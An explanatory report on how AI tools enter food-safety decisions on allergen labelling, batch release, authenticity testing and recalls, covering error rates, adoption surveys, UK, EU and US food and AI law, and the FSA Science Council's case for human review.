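# AI in food-safety decisions on allergens, product release, authenticity and recalls: why they need closer human review

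## The four decisions and where AI enters them

Food businesses have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI), software that learns patterns from data, to read suppliers' documents, inspect products on the line, interpret laboratory results and search production records. Much of this carries little risk. A poor forecast of next week's sandwich sales, for example, mainly costs the business money. But mistakes in four decisions can affect the food people eat: which allergens to declare, whether a batch may go on sale, whether an ingredient is what its seller claims, and what to recall when something has gone wrong.

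In mid-2026, the trade magazine New Food recommended much closer human review of AI in these four decisions than in its other uses, and in some cases recommended that a competent person examine every output. A competent person here means someone with the training and authority to make or overrule the decision. The food business operator, meaning the person or company in charge of the food, remains legally responsible whatever software it buys.

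### What a maker decides

People with a food allergy rely on the ingredient list to avoid a reaction that can kill them. To write that list, the maker has to identify every allergen in the recipe, including those in bought-in ingredients such as stock powder. It also has to judge the risk of cross-contact, the unintended transfer of an allergen into a food. Tesco recalled its Steak and Guinness pies because they contained milk that the label did not declare, according to the Food Standards Agency (FSA), the food regulator for England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

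Product release is the decision to let a batch leave the maker's control and go on sale. A batch, or lot, is a quantity of food made under the same conditions and identified by one code. If the maker discovers a mistake before release, it loses some food, but if it discovers the mistake afterwards, it has to track down food that has already left its control.

Authenticity decisions are about whether a food matches the species, origin, composition or production method that the seller claims. A fraudster may substitute a cheaper raw material or falsify paperwork about its origin. The resulting food is often safe to eat, so there are no illnesses to alert anyone to the fraud.

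The last decision can lead to a withdrawal or a recall. A withdrawal removes food from the supply chain before it reaches consumers, while in a recall, consumers are asked to return or discard food they may already have. *Incidents & Resilience Annual Report 2025/26* (Johnson and Whitby, 2026), a paper for the FSA's board, describes a case from September 2025 in which a business withdrew batches of animal feed after cattle died of suspected botulism. No recall was needed because the public had never bought the feed.

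The maker must also decide which products and batches to recall. In January 2026 a manufacturer recalled infant formula in the UK because it might contain cereulide, a bacterial toxin. As testing continued, the manufacturer added more brands, product lines and batches to the recall.

### One fish pie, from specification to shelf

For example, a factory that makes a chilled cod pie with white sauce and a mashed potato top might buy its sauce base from a supplier, whose specification gives the ingredients and allergens. Somebody has to add that information to the recipe and the label, and the factory may use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text to interpret and produce language, to help. The model reads the specification, which may be a scan in another language, and lists the allergens.

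In *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity*, the FSA's independent Science Council expects manufacturers to combine LLMs with knowledge graphs, which are networks of recorded relationships (for instance, that whey comes from milk). The Council also describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches the relevant regulation or guidance and the model then bases its answer on that text. This reduces the risk of an invented answer but does not remove it.

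If the sauce contains mustard and the model leaves it off the list, the label will omit it too, and few later checks are likely to reveal the mistake. A thermometer can't detect it, and a camera that compares each printed label with the approved design will pass every tray because the approved design is wrong.

Before production starts, the factory also writes a plan under hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP), the standard method for finding hazards and controlling them at set steps. The team lists what could go wrong at each step of the process, then identifies the critical control points, the steps where control is essential to remove a hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. For the pie, cooking is one. The team sets a limit for it, perhaps 70°C for two minutes at the centre, and states who measures it, how often, and what happens to the food when a reading falls short.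 An LLM can draft all of this in minutes, but only someone who knows the kitchen can tell whether the draft covers the right hazards.

When the fish arrives, software can turn the paper certificates and invoices into machine-readable text, and anomaly detection can then search them for unusual patterns, such as a duplicated certificate. If the buyer doubts that the fish is cod, a laboratory can compare a stretch of its DNA with reference sequences, or shine light on a sample and record a spectroscopic fingerprint. A classifier, a model trained on samples of known identity, then labels the result "cod" or "not cod". The FSA Science Council notes that most such tests need expert interpretation before anyone acts on them, and that some are still experimental and contentious.

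On the line, anomaly detection can detect drift in the oven's temperature record before it breaches the limit. At packing, image inspection uses a model trained on many labelled pictures to pick out a bone, a bad seal or the wrong sleeve on the tray. The Council thinks similar systems could match human inspectors at the related task of finding disease in carcasses at abattoirs in controlled conditions, but it lists lighting, presentation and rare conditions among the likely difficulties.

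Once the trays are packed and marked with a batch code, the batch waits for release while the quality manager reviews the cooking record, the inspection rejects and the laboratory results. *Number of Food Recalls Up* (Labs, 2026) reports that many plants can now screen for key microbes within the same shift and decide to hold food before it ships, where they once waited days for an outside laboratory. Some tie the results to decision trees written in advance. AI can gather the evidence and suggest an answer, which is called decision support because a person still decides. If the line ships whatever the software clears, the software has in practice made the decision. Matthew Snider of the software firm SafetyChain told Labs that a two-hour test does not reduce risk by itself, without clear thresholds and people who follow through on them.

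A week later the pie is in a shop and a customer with a mustard allergy has a reaction. The factory has to trace the sauce base to every batch of pie that contains it, and each of those batches to the shops that received it. Software can search the records faster than a person can, but it can't add detail that the records lack. If one code covers a whole day's production, the factory will probably have to recall the whole day's production. The regulator may soon use AI too. Johnson and Whitby report that the FSA plans to use it to help classify the incidents that people report to the agency.

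### Four ways an answer can turn out

All these systems make two kinds of error. A false negative is a hazard or fraud that the system misses, and a false positive is an alarm about food that is safe or genuine. The table uses invented numbers for a system that checks 1,000 labels, 20 of which fail to declare an allergen.

| | Allergen undeclared | Label correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the label | 18 | 49 (false positives) | 67 |
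| System clears the label | 2 (false negatives) | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of sound items that it clears, 931 out of 980, or 95%. Prevalence is the share of items that really have the problem, which is 2%. (Machine-learning researchers call sensitivity "recall", and so does the FSA Science Council, which is unlucky in an industry where a recall is something else entirely.)

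Overall accuracy is just under 95%. A program that cleared every label without checking it would be 98% accurate but miss all 20 dangerous ones, so a single accuracy figure is close to useless for a rare hazard.

Prevalence also changes how likely a flag is to be correct. Only 18 of the 67 flags in the table are real, so nearly three-quarters of those a reviewer checks are false alarms. BRCGS's *Industry update food safety developments recalls and incidents July 2026* (2026) reports that the FSA tested 205 foods for undeclared allergens in its 2025 retail surveillance programme and found 88% satisfactory. If 12% of the 1,000 labels were faulty, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise 152 flags, 108 of them real. Far more of the reviewer's checks would find real faults, but the system would miss 12 bad labels instead of two. A supplier who demonstrates a product on a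 test set full of known failures is showing how it performs when faults are common, whereas in most factories they are hopefully rare.

### How many recalls, and how many for allergens

The most reliable official British figures are for incidents, which are reports of a possible problem. Most incidents never become recalls. The Food Standards Agency recorded 264 allergen incidents in 2024/25, second to 436 for disease-causing microbes. Allergens made up about 14% of that year's total, which was 1,825 according to Food Safety News' *FSA warns of growing complexity as incidents pass 2,000* (2026). In 2025/26 the total rose to 2,073, and allergens were again second. Johnson and Whitby warn that a new recording system, introduced in May 2025, lets staff enter one event under several hazards, which makes it harder to compare categories across the two years.

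Allergens account for a much larger share of the warnings that reach the public. The consultancy RQA Group attributed 35% of the FSA's published alerts for the first half of 2025 to errors in allergen labelling, according to Food Manufacture's *Allergen errors most common cause of UK food recalls, report finds* (2025). Another trade report, Food & Drink Technology's *Allergens and pathogens surge as global supply chain pressures mount*, attributes 60% of UK recalls and 43% of Australian ones to undeclared allergens. As a rough check on the Australian figure, the national agency's own count, in FSANZ's *2025 food recall statistics released*, attributes 38% of 92 recalls in 2025 to undeclared allergens. Because this official figure is below the trade report's, there is some reason to prefer the lower UK estimate, though the two trade reports may be counting different things.

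In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most foods and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees meat and poultry. The National Provisioner, a trade magazine, used agency notices to count 567 recalls under both in 2025, and 261 of them (46%) were for undeclared allergens. The total is not an agency's own figure, and the USDA part is in doubt because the magazine counts 62 recalls while the law firm Pritzker Hageman counts 43 in *2025 meat and poultry recalls for bacteria mark historic low*. The remaining 505 FDA recalls look more reliable, since they fit the 415 that the claims firm Sedgwick counted for the first three quarters, as reported in Food Safety News' *Volumes of recalled food at both the FDA and FSIS have increased* (2025).

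The share of recalls due to allergens is harder to establish for the EU than for Britain or the United States. National authorities handle recalls in the EU, and the shared Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed counts the notifications that authorities send one another. Neither provides an EU-wide figure.

For software buyers, the causes matter more than the exact percentage. FSANZ names packaging errors, accidental cross-contamination and failure to communicate ingredient changes as the main contributors to Australia's allergen recalls. Packaging errors and missed ingredient changes are failures of documents and labels, which LLMs and cameras process. AI could plausibly catch many of these failures, but it could also introduce new ones in the same documents and labels.

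### Who uses AI, and for what

The most direct evidence from the food industry is a survey of 141 people, reported in Ferguson's (2026) Food Safety Magazine column, *Insights on Artificial Intelligence Use in Food Safety*. Of these, 41% said their organisation uses AI in food safety or manufacturing, and about 48% of those users had started less than six months earlier. Most people named LLM products such as ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Claude, which they used to draft procedures, check regulations and summarise data. Only a minority named cameras or sensors. One respondent said AI was "like a member of the HACCP team. In fact, the only member."

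Several of the 59% who answered "no" went on to describe using AI themselves, for research or to keep up with changing standards. Other respondents called their use personal and not a formal part of the job, yet it included reviewing supplier documents. The true figure is therefore probably above 41%, at least in this group, which is small and mixes factory staff with consultants, laboratories and regulators. Ferguson also discloses that he drafted the column with an LLM product in under an hour, and that he always has to verify the LLM's facts because it still makes errors. His percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

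Official UK figures come from far better samples but cover the whole economy. The Office for National Statistics found that 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, up from about 12% in late 2023. The figure is 29% when the smallest firms are included, according to its *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026). The UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026) reports 41%, but only among businesses that handle digitised data. LLMs were the most common type, used by 18% of businesses with ten or more employees, compared with 6% for image processing. Most use was shallow, with only a tenth of the adopters in that size group describing theirs as extensive.

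In the Office for National Statistics figures, 35% of businesses reported using AI, while 55% of employees reported using it for work or education, which matches what Ferguson heard. The questions differ, so the gap does not measure secret use, but some of it surely comes from staff using tools their employer never chose. Paul Armstrong, a commercial lawyer whom New Food interviewed, calls this "a really big risk area". New Food also reports, from the government's data survey, that only 5% of businesses using AI had a formal written policy on it. With allergens, for example, a technologist might paste a specification into a chatbot on her phone and copy the answer into the recipe system. The record would then show an entry by a trained person, and nobody would know that there was an AI output to review.

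None of these surveys counts the plants where AI output routinely determines one of the four decisions. A questionnaire can fail to distinguish a system that rejects trays every day from a pilot, where the new method runs alongside the old one but isn't used to make decisions.

The research literature is no substitute for that count, because a published study is not a working installation. A review in npj Science of Food, by researchers at Wageningen Food Safety Research and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, covered 161 studies. The largest group dealt with detecting microbiological hazards, according to Food Safety Magazine. The review's coverage ends in April 2024, before the current generation of models. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Postharvest Food Safety Control of Animal-Source Foods*, a review from June 2026, many published systems are still far from routine use,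 and the best prospects are in narrow tools, such as cameras that prescreen products and sensors that detect cold-chain problems.

Researchers have tested image inspection and laboratory classifiers at length, but few of the people in Ferguson's survey mentioned having them. Many of those people do use LLMs, but the benefit they can show is mostly time saved. Ferguson found almost no hard data connecting AI with safer food.

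## Who is responsible when AI informs the decision

Food law places its duties on the business that makes or sells the food, and those duties stay the same whatever tools the business uses. If an LLM leaves mustard off the label of a cod pie, the factory is in the same legal position as if a technologist had left it off. Among the main food laws of the EU, Britain and the United States, only the American rules come close to requiring a trained person to look at the records. EU and British law mostly regulates the result, and the case for human review under it comes from advisers and from what a business would have to prove in court.

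### Food law in the EU and Britain

Regulation 178/2002, usually called the general food law, is the basic text. It applies directly in the EU, and Great Britain kept its own version after Brexit. Article 14 forbids businesses from selling unsafe food, meaning food that is injurious to health or unfit to eat. Authorities consider the information on the label when they judge whether a food is injurious, so a pie with undeclared mustard can be unsafe even though most people could eat it without harm.

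Article 14 also treats a whole batch as unsafe if one pie in it is unsafe, unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest of the batch is unsafe. A factory that wants to keep half a day's pies on sale therefore needs evidence about those pies, and a model's prediction that they are probably safe is unlikely to be enough.

Article 18 requires every business to be able to name its ingredient suppliers and the businesses it sold to. Article 19 requires a business to start withdrawing food it has supplied, and to tell the authorities, once it "considers or has reason to believe" that the food is unsafe. If the food may have reached consumers, the business must tell them the reason for the withdrawal, and must recall the food if nothing less would protect them.

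AI makes it harder to say when a business had "reason to believe" there was a problem. If anomaly detection flags a cooking record on Monday night and nobody opens the alert until Thursday, a prosecutor could argue that the business had that reason on Monday. No court seems to have ruled on this, but the possibility is a good argument for assigning someone to read the alerts.

Regulation 1169/2011, which governs food labels, lists 14 allergens, including mustard, that the maker must declare and emphasise in the ingredient list. Article 8 makes the business under whose name the food is sold responsible for the presence and accuracy of that information. If the pie carries a supermarket's own brand, the supermarket is responsible for the label, even if it knows nothing about the software the factory used to read the sauce specification. The sauce supplier must give the factory enough information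 to label the pie correctly.

For authenticity, the general food law prohibits labelling that misleads consumers. In Great Britain, a business also breaks the Food Safety Act 1990 if it sells a customer a different or poorer food than the one requested, or describes food falsely.

The British and EU texts may soon converge again. Pettifer (2026), in *Chief Executive's Report to the Board*, describes a planned UK–EU agreement on food, animal and plant health, under which Britain would follow EU rules in these areas as they change (dynamic alignment). The government hopes the agreement will benefit businesses from mid-2027.

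### The due diligence defence

A prosecutor in a British food case doesn't usually have to show that the business meant harm. The main protection for a careful business is section 21 of the Food Safety Act, which gives it a defence if it can prove that it took "all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence" to avoid the offence.

Reliance on software is a weak defence by itself, because the business chose the software. The pie factory would have a stronger defence if it could show that it had tested the model on its own suppliers' specifications, including bad scans and foreign ones, and that a competent person had checked the model's list of allergens against the original document before anyone approved the label. The FSA Science Council recommends logs that separate AI outputs from human decisions, partly because they would support this defence. It also warns that businesses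 could weaken the defence by using AI whose outputs they can't explain, audit or challenge. Both points are sensible, but no reported judgment seems to have tested them.

Section 20 of the Act lets prosecutors charge another person whose act or default caused the offence. In principle, that could be a software supplier. But Paul Armstrong, the lawyer New Food interviewed, advises food businesses that they "can't point to that system provider" when an AI system gets a safety or recall duty wrong. The magazine also cites guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces much of British consumer law. Under that guidance, a business remains responsible when an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) acts illegally, even if a third party supplied the agent.

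### The American rules on who reviews the records

The FDA's preventive controls rule (21 CFR Part 117) covers most American food factories outside meat and poultry. Seafood and juice have separate rules, and very small firms have lighter ones. A factory must write a food safety plan that identifies hazards and sets controls for them. If any hazard needs a preventive control, the factory must also have a written recall plan. Allergens count as a hazard, so the food safety plan must cover both cross-contact and labelling. Economically motivated fraud counts only if it could make someone ill.

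The rule also creates the role of preventive controls qualified individual, a person with recognised training, or equivalent experience, in developing and applying a food safety system. This person must write the plan, validate the controls (gather evidence that they work) and review records, or oversee this work. An AI model can't fill the role because it isn't an individual. But the rule doesn't stop the qualified individual from using AI to draft the plan or sort the records, and the word "oversee" leaves unclear how much of the reading he or she could delegate.

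The review is meant to confirm that the records are complete, the factory followed its plan, the controls work and staff made appropriate decisions when something went wrong. The reviewer must check monitoring and corrective-action records within seven working days of the date of the record, or longer if the factory justifies it in writing. Other records, such as product tests and instrument calibrations, must be checked within a reasonable time. Many chilled meals last less than seven working days, so a factory can comply with the rule and still review the cooking record after customers have eaten the food.

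A separate FDA rule on traceability would give recall software much better data. It covers listed foods, including leafy greens, shell eggs, soft cheeses and many kinds of fish. Businesses must record specified details when they pack, ship, receive or transform these foods, link the details to a lot code, and supply them to the FDA within 24 hours of a request. Compliance was due in January 2026, but in August 2025 the FDA proposed a 30-month delay, and Congress later directed it not to enforce the rule before 20 July 2028. Until then, recall software in the US will often have to search the same patchy records that people search now.

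### What the FSA's scientific advisers concluded

British food law has no review duty as specific as the American one. The closest thing to official advice on human review of AI in food is the FSA Science Council's report, whose evidence came mainly from a one-day workshop. The Council says 43 people from food businesses, regulators, assurance providers, universities and technology developers met in London on 9 June 2025. They discussed four hypothetical uses of AI in small groups, and each person joined two 75-minute discussions. Afterwards, participants could submit the three issues they thought mattered most. The Council then grouped the notes by theme and compared them with published research.

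The main worries and proposals, as the FSA Science Council records them, were as follows.

| Hypothetical use | What worried participants | What they proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking manufactured foods for allergens and legal compliance | Staff trust a convincing answer, and a badly run business hides behind impressive plans | Apply the same safeguards as for any other tool, and put a date on each AI risk assessment |
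| Compiling evidence for third-party certification | Software takes falsified records at face value | Link each conclusion to its source, and let users challenge it |
| Detecting disease in abattoirs | The system misses rare conditions, or gradually takes over decisions that nobody meant to give it | Run it alongside human inspectors for six months or more, then introduce it in stages |
| Checking import documents at ports | An LLM invents plausible details | Show a confidence level and reasons, and have people sample the results even when all seems well |

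One participant gave an example of what software might miss. If a temperature record is written in the same pen across shifts, somebody may have filled it all in at one sitting. A program that reads only the temperatures would not detect this.

Participants did not assume that people always do better than AI. Two auditors can visit the same factory and reach different conclusions, and auditors see only a small selection of the records, whereas software could read all of them. Several contributors wanted AI to match or improve on current results and thought it unfair to demand perfection. For ports, participants agreed that no single accuracy figure would justify removing human oversight everywhere.

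A workshop like this shows what informed people worry about, but not how often those things happen. The FSA Science Council acknowledges that it had little evidence from AI in large-scale industrial use.

The Council concluded that AI should only support decisions, and that people should make every safety-critical decision. It wants every safety process to have a named human owner who is competent for the role. AI may analyse data, recognise patterns and flag anomalies, but it must not replace human judgement at HACCP decision points.

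Read literally, this would rule out some equipment that factories have used for decades. A metal detector rejects packs automatically, and few people would want a manager to approve each rejection. The Council probably doesn't mean to ban that, because it allows businesses to assign tasks to AI as long as people supervise, validate and routinely check the system. But it doesn't explain where a task ends and a decision begins. That line is fairly easy to draw for a camera that ejects trays, but much harder for software that marks a batch "ready to ship" and waits for a busy manager to press a button.

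The FSA Science Council addressed six recommendations to the FSA:

1. Publish guidance for food businesses, making clear that AI may only support decisions and that people remain accountable.
2. Monitor how food businesses adopt AI and what effects it has.
3. Promote better data and common data standards, without putting smaller firms at a disadvantage.
4. Support standards for testing AI systems and an industry-led code of practice.
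5. Work with other regulators, in the UK and abroad, on governance and auditing.
6. Press for research on how food workers and directors deal with AI, including whether they trust it too much.

The Council found no evidence that AI currently requires new food safety regulation, as long as people remain accountable and the FSA stays vigilant. It suggested that validation standards, data governance or liability may need attention later if businesses adopt AI faster or new kinds of tools bring new risks.

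The conclusion follows fairly easily from the structure of food law. A ban on selling unsafe food covers food that AI made unsafe, so the law has no gap to fill. It is harder to know whether inspectors could discover that an AI system was failing before it hurt someone, and a workshop about hypothetical systems couldn't settle that. The finding also covers only the tools known in 2025, when the FSA Science Council could not foresee where AI agents might fit into food assurance. By mid-2026 the Competition and Markets Authority already had guidance for businesses that use AI agents.

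### The report's status, and what the FSA has done since

The report is non-binding advice and, according to its disclaimer, does not necessarily represent the views of the FSA or its board. The project chair, Simon Pearson, declared that he is a director of two companies that use AI, one for crop forecasting and the other for mushroom harvesting. The FSA's executive decided that this needed no special measures, which seems reasonable because neither company's declared business is checking food safety.

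New Food dates the report to June 2026, but the FSA Science Council published it on 28 October 2025. The mix-up may come from the workshop, which took place in June 2025.

Its first recommendation, guidance for food businesses, is the most relevant to human review, and the FSA does not appear to have acted on it by early October 2026. In March, the FSA's chief executive, Pettifer, announced a report on how AI may affect food safety and speed up the use of biotechnology in food. That sounds more like a forecast than practical guidance for factories. In June, *Annual Science Update from FSA's Chief Scientific Adviser* (Young, 2026) discussed AI only as a tool for the agency's own use. Young also recommended that the FSA track and report its responses to the Science Council's recommendations.

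The latest official update came in September, when Pierce (2026) wrote in *Annual science update to the FSA Board* that the agency had "considered" all six recommendations as part of its continuing work on AI. She didn't say which it had accepted. The FSA's advisers do at least apply the principle to the agency's own science. In October 2025 the Committee on Toxicity held a workshop on using AI to assess chemical risks, and Pierce reports its conclusion that AI should augment experts without replacing them.

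### The argument over new standards

The FSA Science Council reports that participants at the June 2025 workshop disagreed on whether AI in food safety needs its own standards. The disagreement came up in the discussion of manufactured foods, where facilitators asked what should govern the transparency, traceability and reproducibility of an AI risk assessment that informs a label.

Some people thought the existing system could handle businesses' use of AI. An inspector already judges a business by its results, and if they get worse, the business has to explain why, whether the cause is a new oven or a new AI model. They also thought that unnecessary standards might hamper innovation, and that any standard could soon be out of date because the tools keep changing. One participant accepted the need for transparency and traceability but thought reproducibility was the AI industry's concern,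 not the FSA's.

Another participant imagined a recall at a factory with an AI-trained X-ray machine, and expected the FSA to ask how the developers had trained it. Even if the factory answered honestly, neither side would know whether the answer was good enough without a standard. Participants who discussed certification wanted an agreed validation standard. Those who discussed abattoirs went further and proposed formal certification before use, with new validation after any material change to the system or its training data.

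Judging a business by its results works when failures show up quickly. If a model starts to reject good pies, the factory will notice within hours. But if it misses mustard in one specification out of 200, the first sign may be a customer in hospital. The case for a standard on testing before use is therefore strong for rare and severe hazards, but much weaker for AI in food factories generally.

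The Council proposed an industry-led code of practice, with the FSA as convenor and adviser. Industry could update a code faster than Parliament can amend a law. But a voluntary code mostly reaches businesses that want to follow it, and some participants worried most about the rest, the poorly run firms that might use AI to produce plans that look excellent but that nobody on site understands.

### Whether the EU AI Act treats these uses as high-risk

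The EU regulates AI systems directly. Its AI Act sets the strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including that they be designed so people can oversee them effectively. Those requirements will not apply to most AI used in the four food decisions.

The Act can classify a system as high-risk because of its intended use. It lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and some kinds of biometric identification, but food safety isn't among them. The entry on critical infrastructure covers supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not food. So an LLM that reads allergen specifications, or a classifier that decides whether a fillet is cod, is not high-risk merely because a mistake could hurt or cheat somebody.

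The Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, including some machinery, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body before sale. The pie line might have two cameras. One stops a blade when a worker's hand comes too close. That is a safety function of the machine, so this camera could well be high-risk. The other looks for bones and ejects the tray when it finds one. It protects whoever eats the pie, but its failure wouldn't make the machine more dangerous, so it probably isn't high-risk. A lawyer could still argue otherwise, because the definition of a safety component includes parts whose failure endangers people's health. The European Commission's guidelines on classification might settle this, but according to New Food they were still a draft in mid-2026, open for comment until 23 July.

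New Food's article also describes a political agreement in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", published in the National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the law took effect on 27 July. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers also argued over how the Act should apply to machinery, so anyone who buys or builds it should check the amended text rather than rely on the 2024 original.

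The Act requires little of ordinary food-safety tools. New Food points to the AI literacy duty, which since February 2025 has required businesses that supply or use AI to take steps to ensure their staff understand it. The Commission proposed softening that duty in the Omnibus, which is another reason to read the final text. The EU has drafted specific rules for AI in the manufacture of medicines but has nothing comparable for food.

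The UK has no general AI law and relies on existing law for each use. A British food manufacturer that uses AI is therefore still subject to the Food Safety Act, including its due diligence defence.

### Claims against the software supplier

Whether a business can recover the cost of a recall caused by a software failure depends mostly on its contract with the supplier. The FSA Science Council thinks suppliers should have the main responsibility for making sure their tools suit the job and work on real business data, with help from the food business. It also wants contracts to state who is responsible for validation and updates, and what the supplier must disclose about performance.

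This is realistic for an inspection system that a supplier builds for one factory, but much less so for a general chatbot. New Food notes that customers have little power to change the standard terms of mass-market assistants. Many food-safety staff use LLM products, so a good number of businesses may be relying on suppliers that have promised them almost nothing.

Consumers harmed by a product can separately seek compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which New Food reports expressly includes software and AI systems. It covers products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and in some technically difficult cases they can presume the defect or the causal link.

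Food counted as a product under the old directive, so a customer who reacted to undeclared mustard in a pie could already claim against the factory that made it. Under the new directive, she might also try to claim against the maker of the software. She would have to trace her reaction to a defect in software whose output the factory's staff should have checked, so most people would probably find it simpler to sue the factory. The factory cannot use the directive to recover the cost of a recall, because only individuals can claim under it.

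In Britain the equivalent law is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, but it is doubtful whether it covers software supplied without a physical product. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, planned to consult on product liability in the second half of 2026, according to New Food. In 2025 it warned that autonomous AI could create "liability gaps" in which no person or company is liable for harm, and the FSA Science Council repeats that warning. For food offences the gap looks small, since the law already holds the seller responsible. Compensation is less certain, particularly how much of it a food business could pass on to its supplier.

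### The FAO, Codex and the certification schemes

International bodies have so far written mostly for governments. *Artificial Intelligence for Food Safety* (van Meer, van der Velden and Takeuchi, 2025), written for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), reviews the literature, real-world uses and regulation. According to Food Safety Magazine, its recommendations to food safety authorities include stronger AI governance that prioritizes transparency, accountability and human rights, along with staff training, better data systems and more cooperation between public bodies, companies and researchers. These aims are reasonable for a ministry, but a quality manager can't use them to decide which outputs to check.

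Codex Alimentarius, through which the FAO and the World Health Organization set international food standards, has more influence on factories because many countries base their HACCP rules on its principles. Under its general principles of food hygiene, food businesses are responsible for safe food and should validate their controls. That would include controls that depend on AI, but Codex revised the text before LLMs came into wide use and appears to have no standard on AI.

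Private certification may matter sooner. Supermarkets commonly require suppliers to be certified under a scheme such as BRCGS or FSSC 22000, which involves regular factory audits. It isn't clear that any large scheme has decided what an auditor should accept from an AI system, although existing requirements on competence, records and proof that controls work would still apply. The FSA Science Council records that some participants at the workshop proposed "assurance blueprints", which would specify the decisions that must remain with a person. If a large scheme adopted one, a factory might have to prove human review to keep its supermarket contracts, even if the law didn't require it.

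## How the cost of an error sets the level of review

How closely people check an AI output should depend on what happens if it is wrong, according to New Food. For lower-risk uses, a business can check a sample of outputs or only the unusual cases. New Food recommends closer review, sometimes of every case, for decisions on allergens, product release, authenticity and recalls.

The advice comes from the magazine itself, not from a law, a regulator or the lawyer it interviewed, and the article doesn't explain which systems need a check of every case. But others in the industry make a similar distinction. In IFT's *Can AI Improve Food Safety?*, from the magazine of the Institute of Food Technologists, Hal King, a former director of food safety at the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A, argues that an AI system should never make a food-safety decision alone. He also says he knows of no business that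 lets AI output inform final food-safety decisions, although one respondent to Ferguson's survey called AI the only member of the HACCP team. Shawn Stevens, a food-industry lawyer, would be comfortable defending to a jury lower-risk uses, such as monitoring cleaning practices, if they add to existing controls. These are professional opinions, and neither man offers data.

Microbiologists have graded their checks in this way for years. ICMSF (2020), a slide set from the International Commission on Microbiological Specifications for Foods, sorts risks into 15 cases according to how harmful the microbe is, who will eat the food, and how people will handle and use it. Higher cases require stricter sampling plans. The scheme is for testing food, but the same logic applies to software.

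### What makes an error expensive

The most obvious reason for closer review is the severity of the possible harm. Undeclared mustard can kill an allergic customer. The danger of a wrongly released batch depends on the defect, which could be *Listeria* or only a crooked sleeve, and a batch missed in a recall still carries the hazard that prompted it. Authenticity errors are usually less harmful, because a customer who gets pollock instead of cod has usually lost only some money. Pierce reports that the FSA's retail survey found goat meat substitution, after which its National Food Crime Unit alerted the industry. The harm there is mostly deception, though it could be serious for someone who avoids certain meats for religious reasons. Some frauds are also unsafe. New Food's *All Food Standards Agency (FSA) articles* includes the conviction of four men for diverting unfit meat into the human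 food chain.

An allergic reaction can start within minutes of a meal, before anyone can correct the label. Bacteria usually take hours or days to make people ill, but customers eat most chilled pies within days of release, so the factory still has little time to act. During a recall, people may be eating the food while the factory works out which batches to include. Fraud is rarely as urgent. If an audit finds three months later that a fish was falsely sold as cod, the buyer can stop ordering it and claim the money back.

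A refund undoes most of the harm of being sold the wrong fish, but a death is irreversible. Release matters because mistakes are no longer easy to correct after it. A manufacturer can widen a recall that was too narrow, as the infant formula manufacturer did in January 2026, but this is too late for anyone who has already consumed food from the batches first left out.

One output can also reach many people. Pieminister recalled ten varieties of pie because their labels overstated the shelf life by a year, according to New Food. *Irish meat processor recalls widely sold dish due to allergen labelling blunder* (West, 2026) describes a recall of a popular ready-made dish. Nothing suggests that AI caused either mistake. In the infant formula case, according to Pierce, the initial root cause was a contaminated oil that more than one manufacturer used.

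An AI error can affect many products because AI tends to repeat its mistakes. A tired technologist who misses a footnote in one specification will probably read the next one correctly, whereas a model that can't read footnotes in a certain layout may miss all of them, at every factory that uses it. A classifier may fail on every sample of a species it wasn't trained on, release software may misread one oven's log every day, and tracing software may always leave out leftover sauce that goes into the next day's batch.

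Authenticity decisions need closer review mainly because nobody downstream is likely to notice an error. A bad sales forecast shows up within days as empty shelves or wasted food. But if pollock is sold as cod, few people can tell the difference in a sauce and nobody falls ill, so the fraud can continue for years. Errors in the other three decisions are also hard to catch later. Few later checks would find an allergen missing from an approved label, and release is the last check before sale. If the factory leaves a batch out of a recall, it may only find out when somebody else falls ill.

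The two kinds of error also do unequal harm. A false alarm about a label wastes a few minutes of a technologist's time, while a missed allergen can put someone in hospital. The difference is smaller at product release, where a false alarm can hold up good pies while their shelf life runs down. IFT describes a hypothetical plant where an algorithm detects conditions that have preceded *Listeria*, although there is no positive test, the product meets its specification and the production schedule is full. Asked whether to stop the line, Jeff Varcoe, who runs food safety at the J.M. Smucker Co., says it depends. Matt Henderson of Land O'Frost, another food company, would take targeted action instead of shutting down immediately.

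False alarms can be very expensive in recalls and authenticity checks. An unnecessary recall destroys good food and frightens people, and a false accusation of fraud could ruin an honest supplier. A competent person should therefore check both the alarms and the all-clears in these two areas.

All these reasons apply to allergens, but only reach and the lack of later checks apply strongly to authenticity. New Food's single group is therefore a little too broad. A factory could reasonably check every allergen list but closely review authenticity results only for ingredients that are expensive, often faked or dangerous if faked.

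### A rule for when to review

Most of these reasons fit into one calculation. Suppose the software clears a case. Let *p* be the chance that this is a dangerous error, *r* the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, *H* the cost of the harm if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review. Without review, the expected loss is *pH*. With review, the business pays *c* and still loses *p*(1 − *r*)*H* on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. Review is therefore worthwhile when

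*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*

Severity and reach increase *H*, and so does harm that nobody can undo. A later check that would probably catch the error reduces it.

Manufacturers have used a similar rule for decades. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains the all-or-none rule of the American quality-control expert W. Edwards Deming. The buyer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of repairing a product that contains a bad one. The buyer should inspect every part if the share of bad parts is higher than the result, and none if it is lower.

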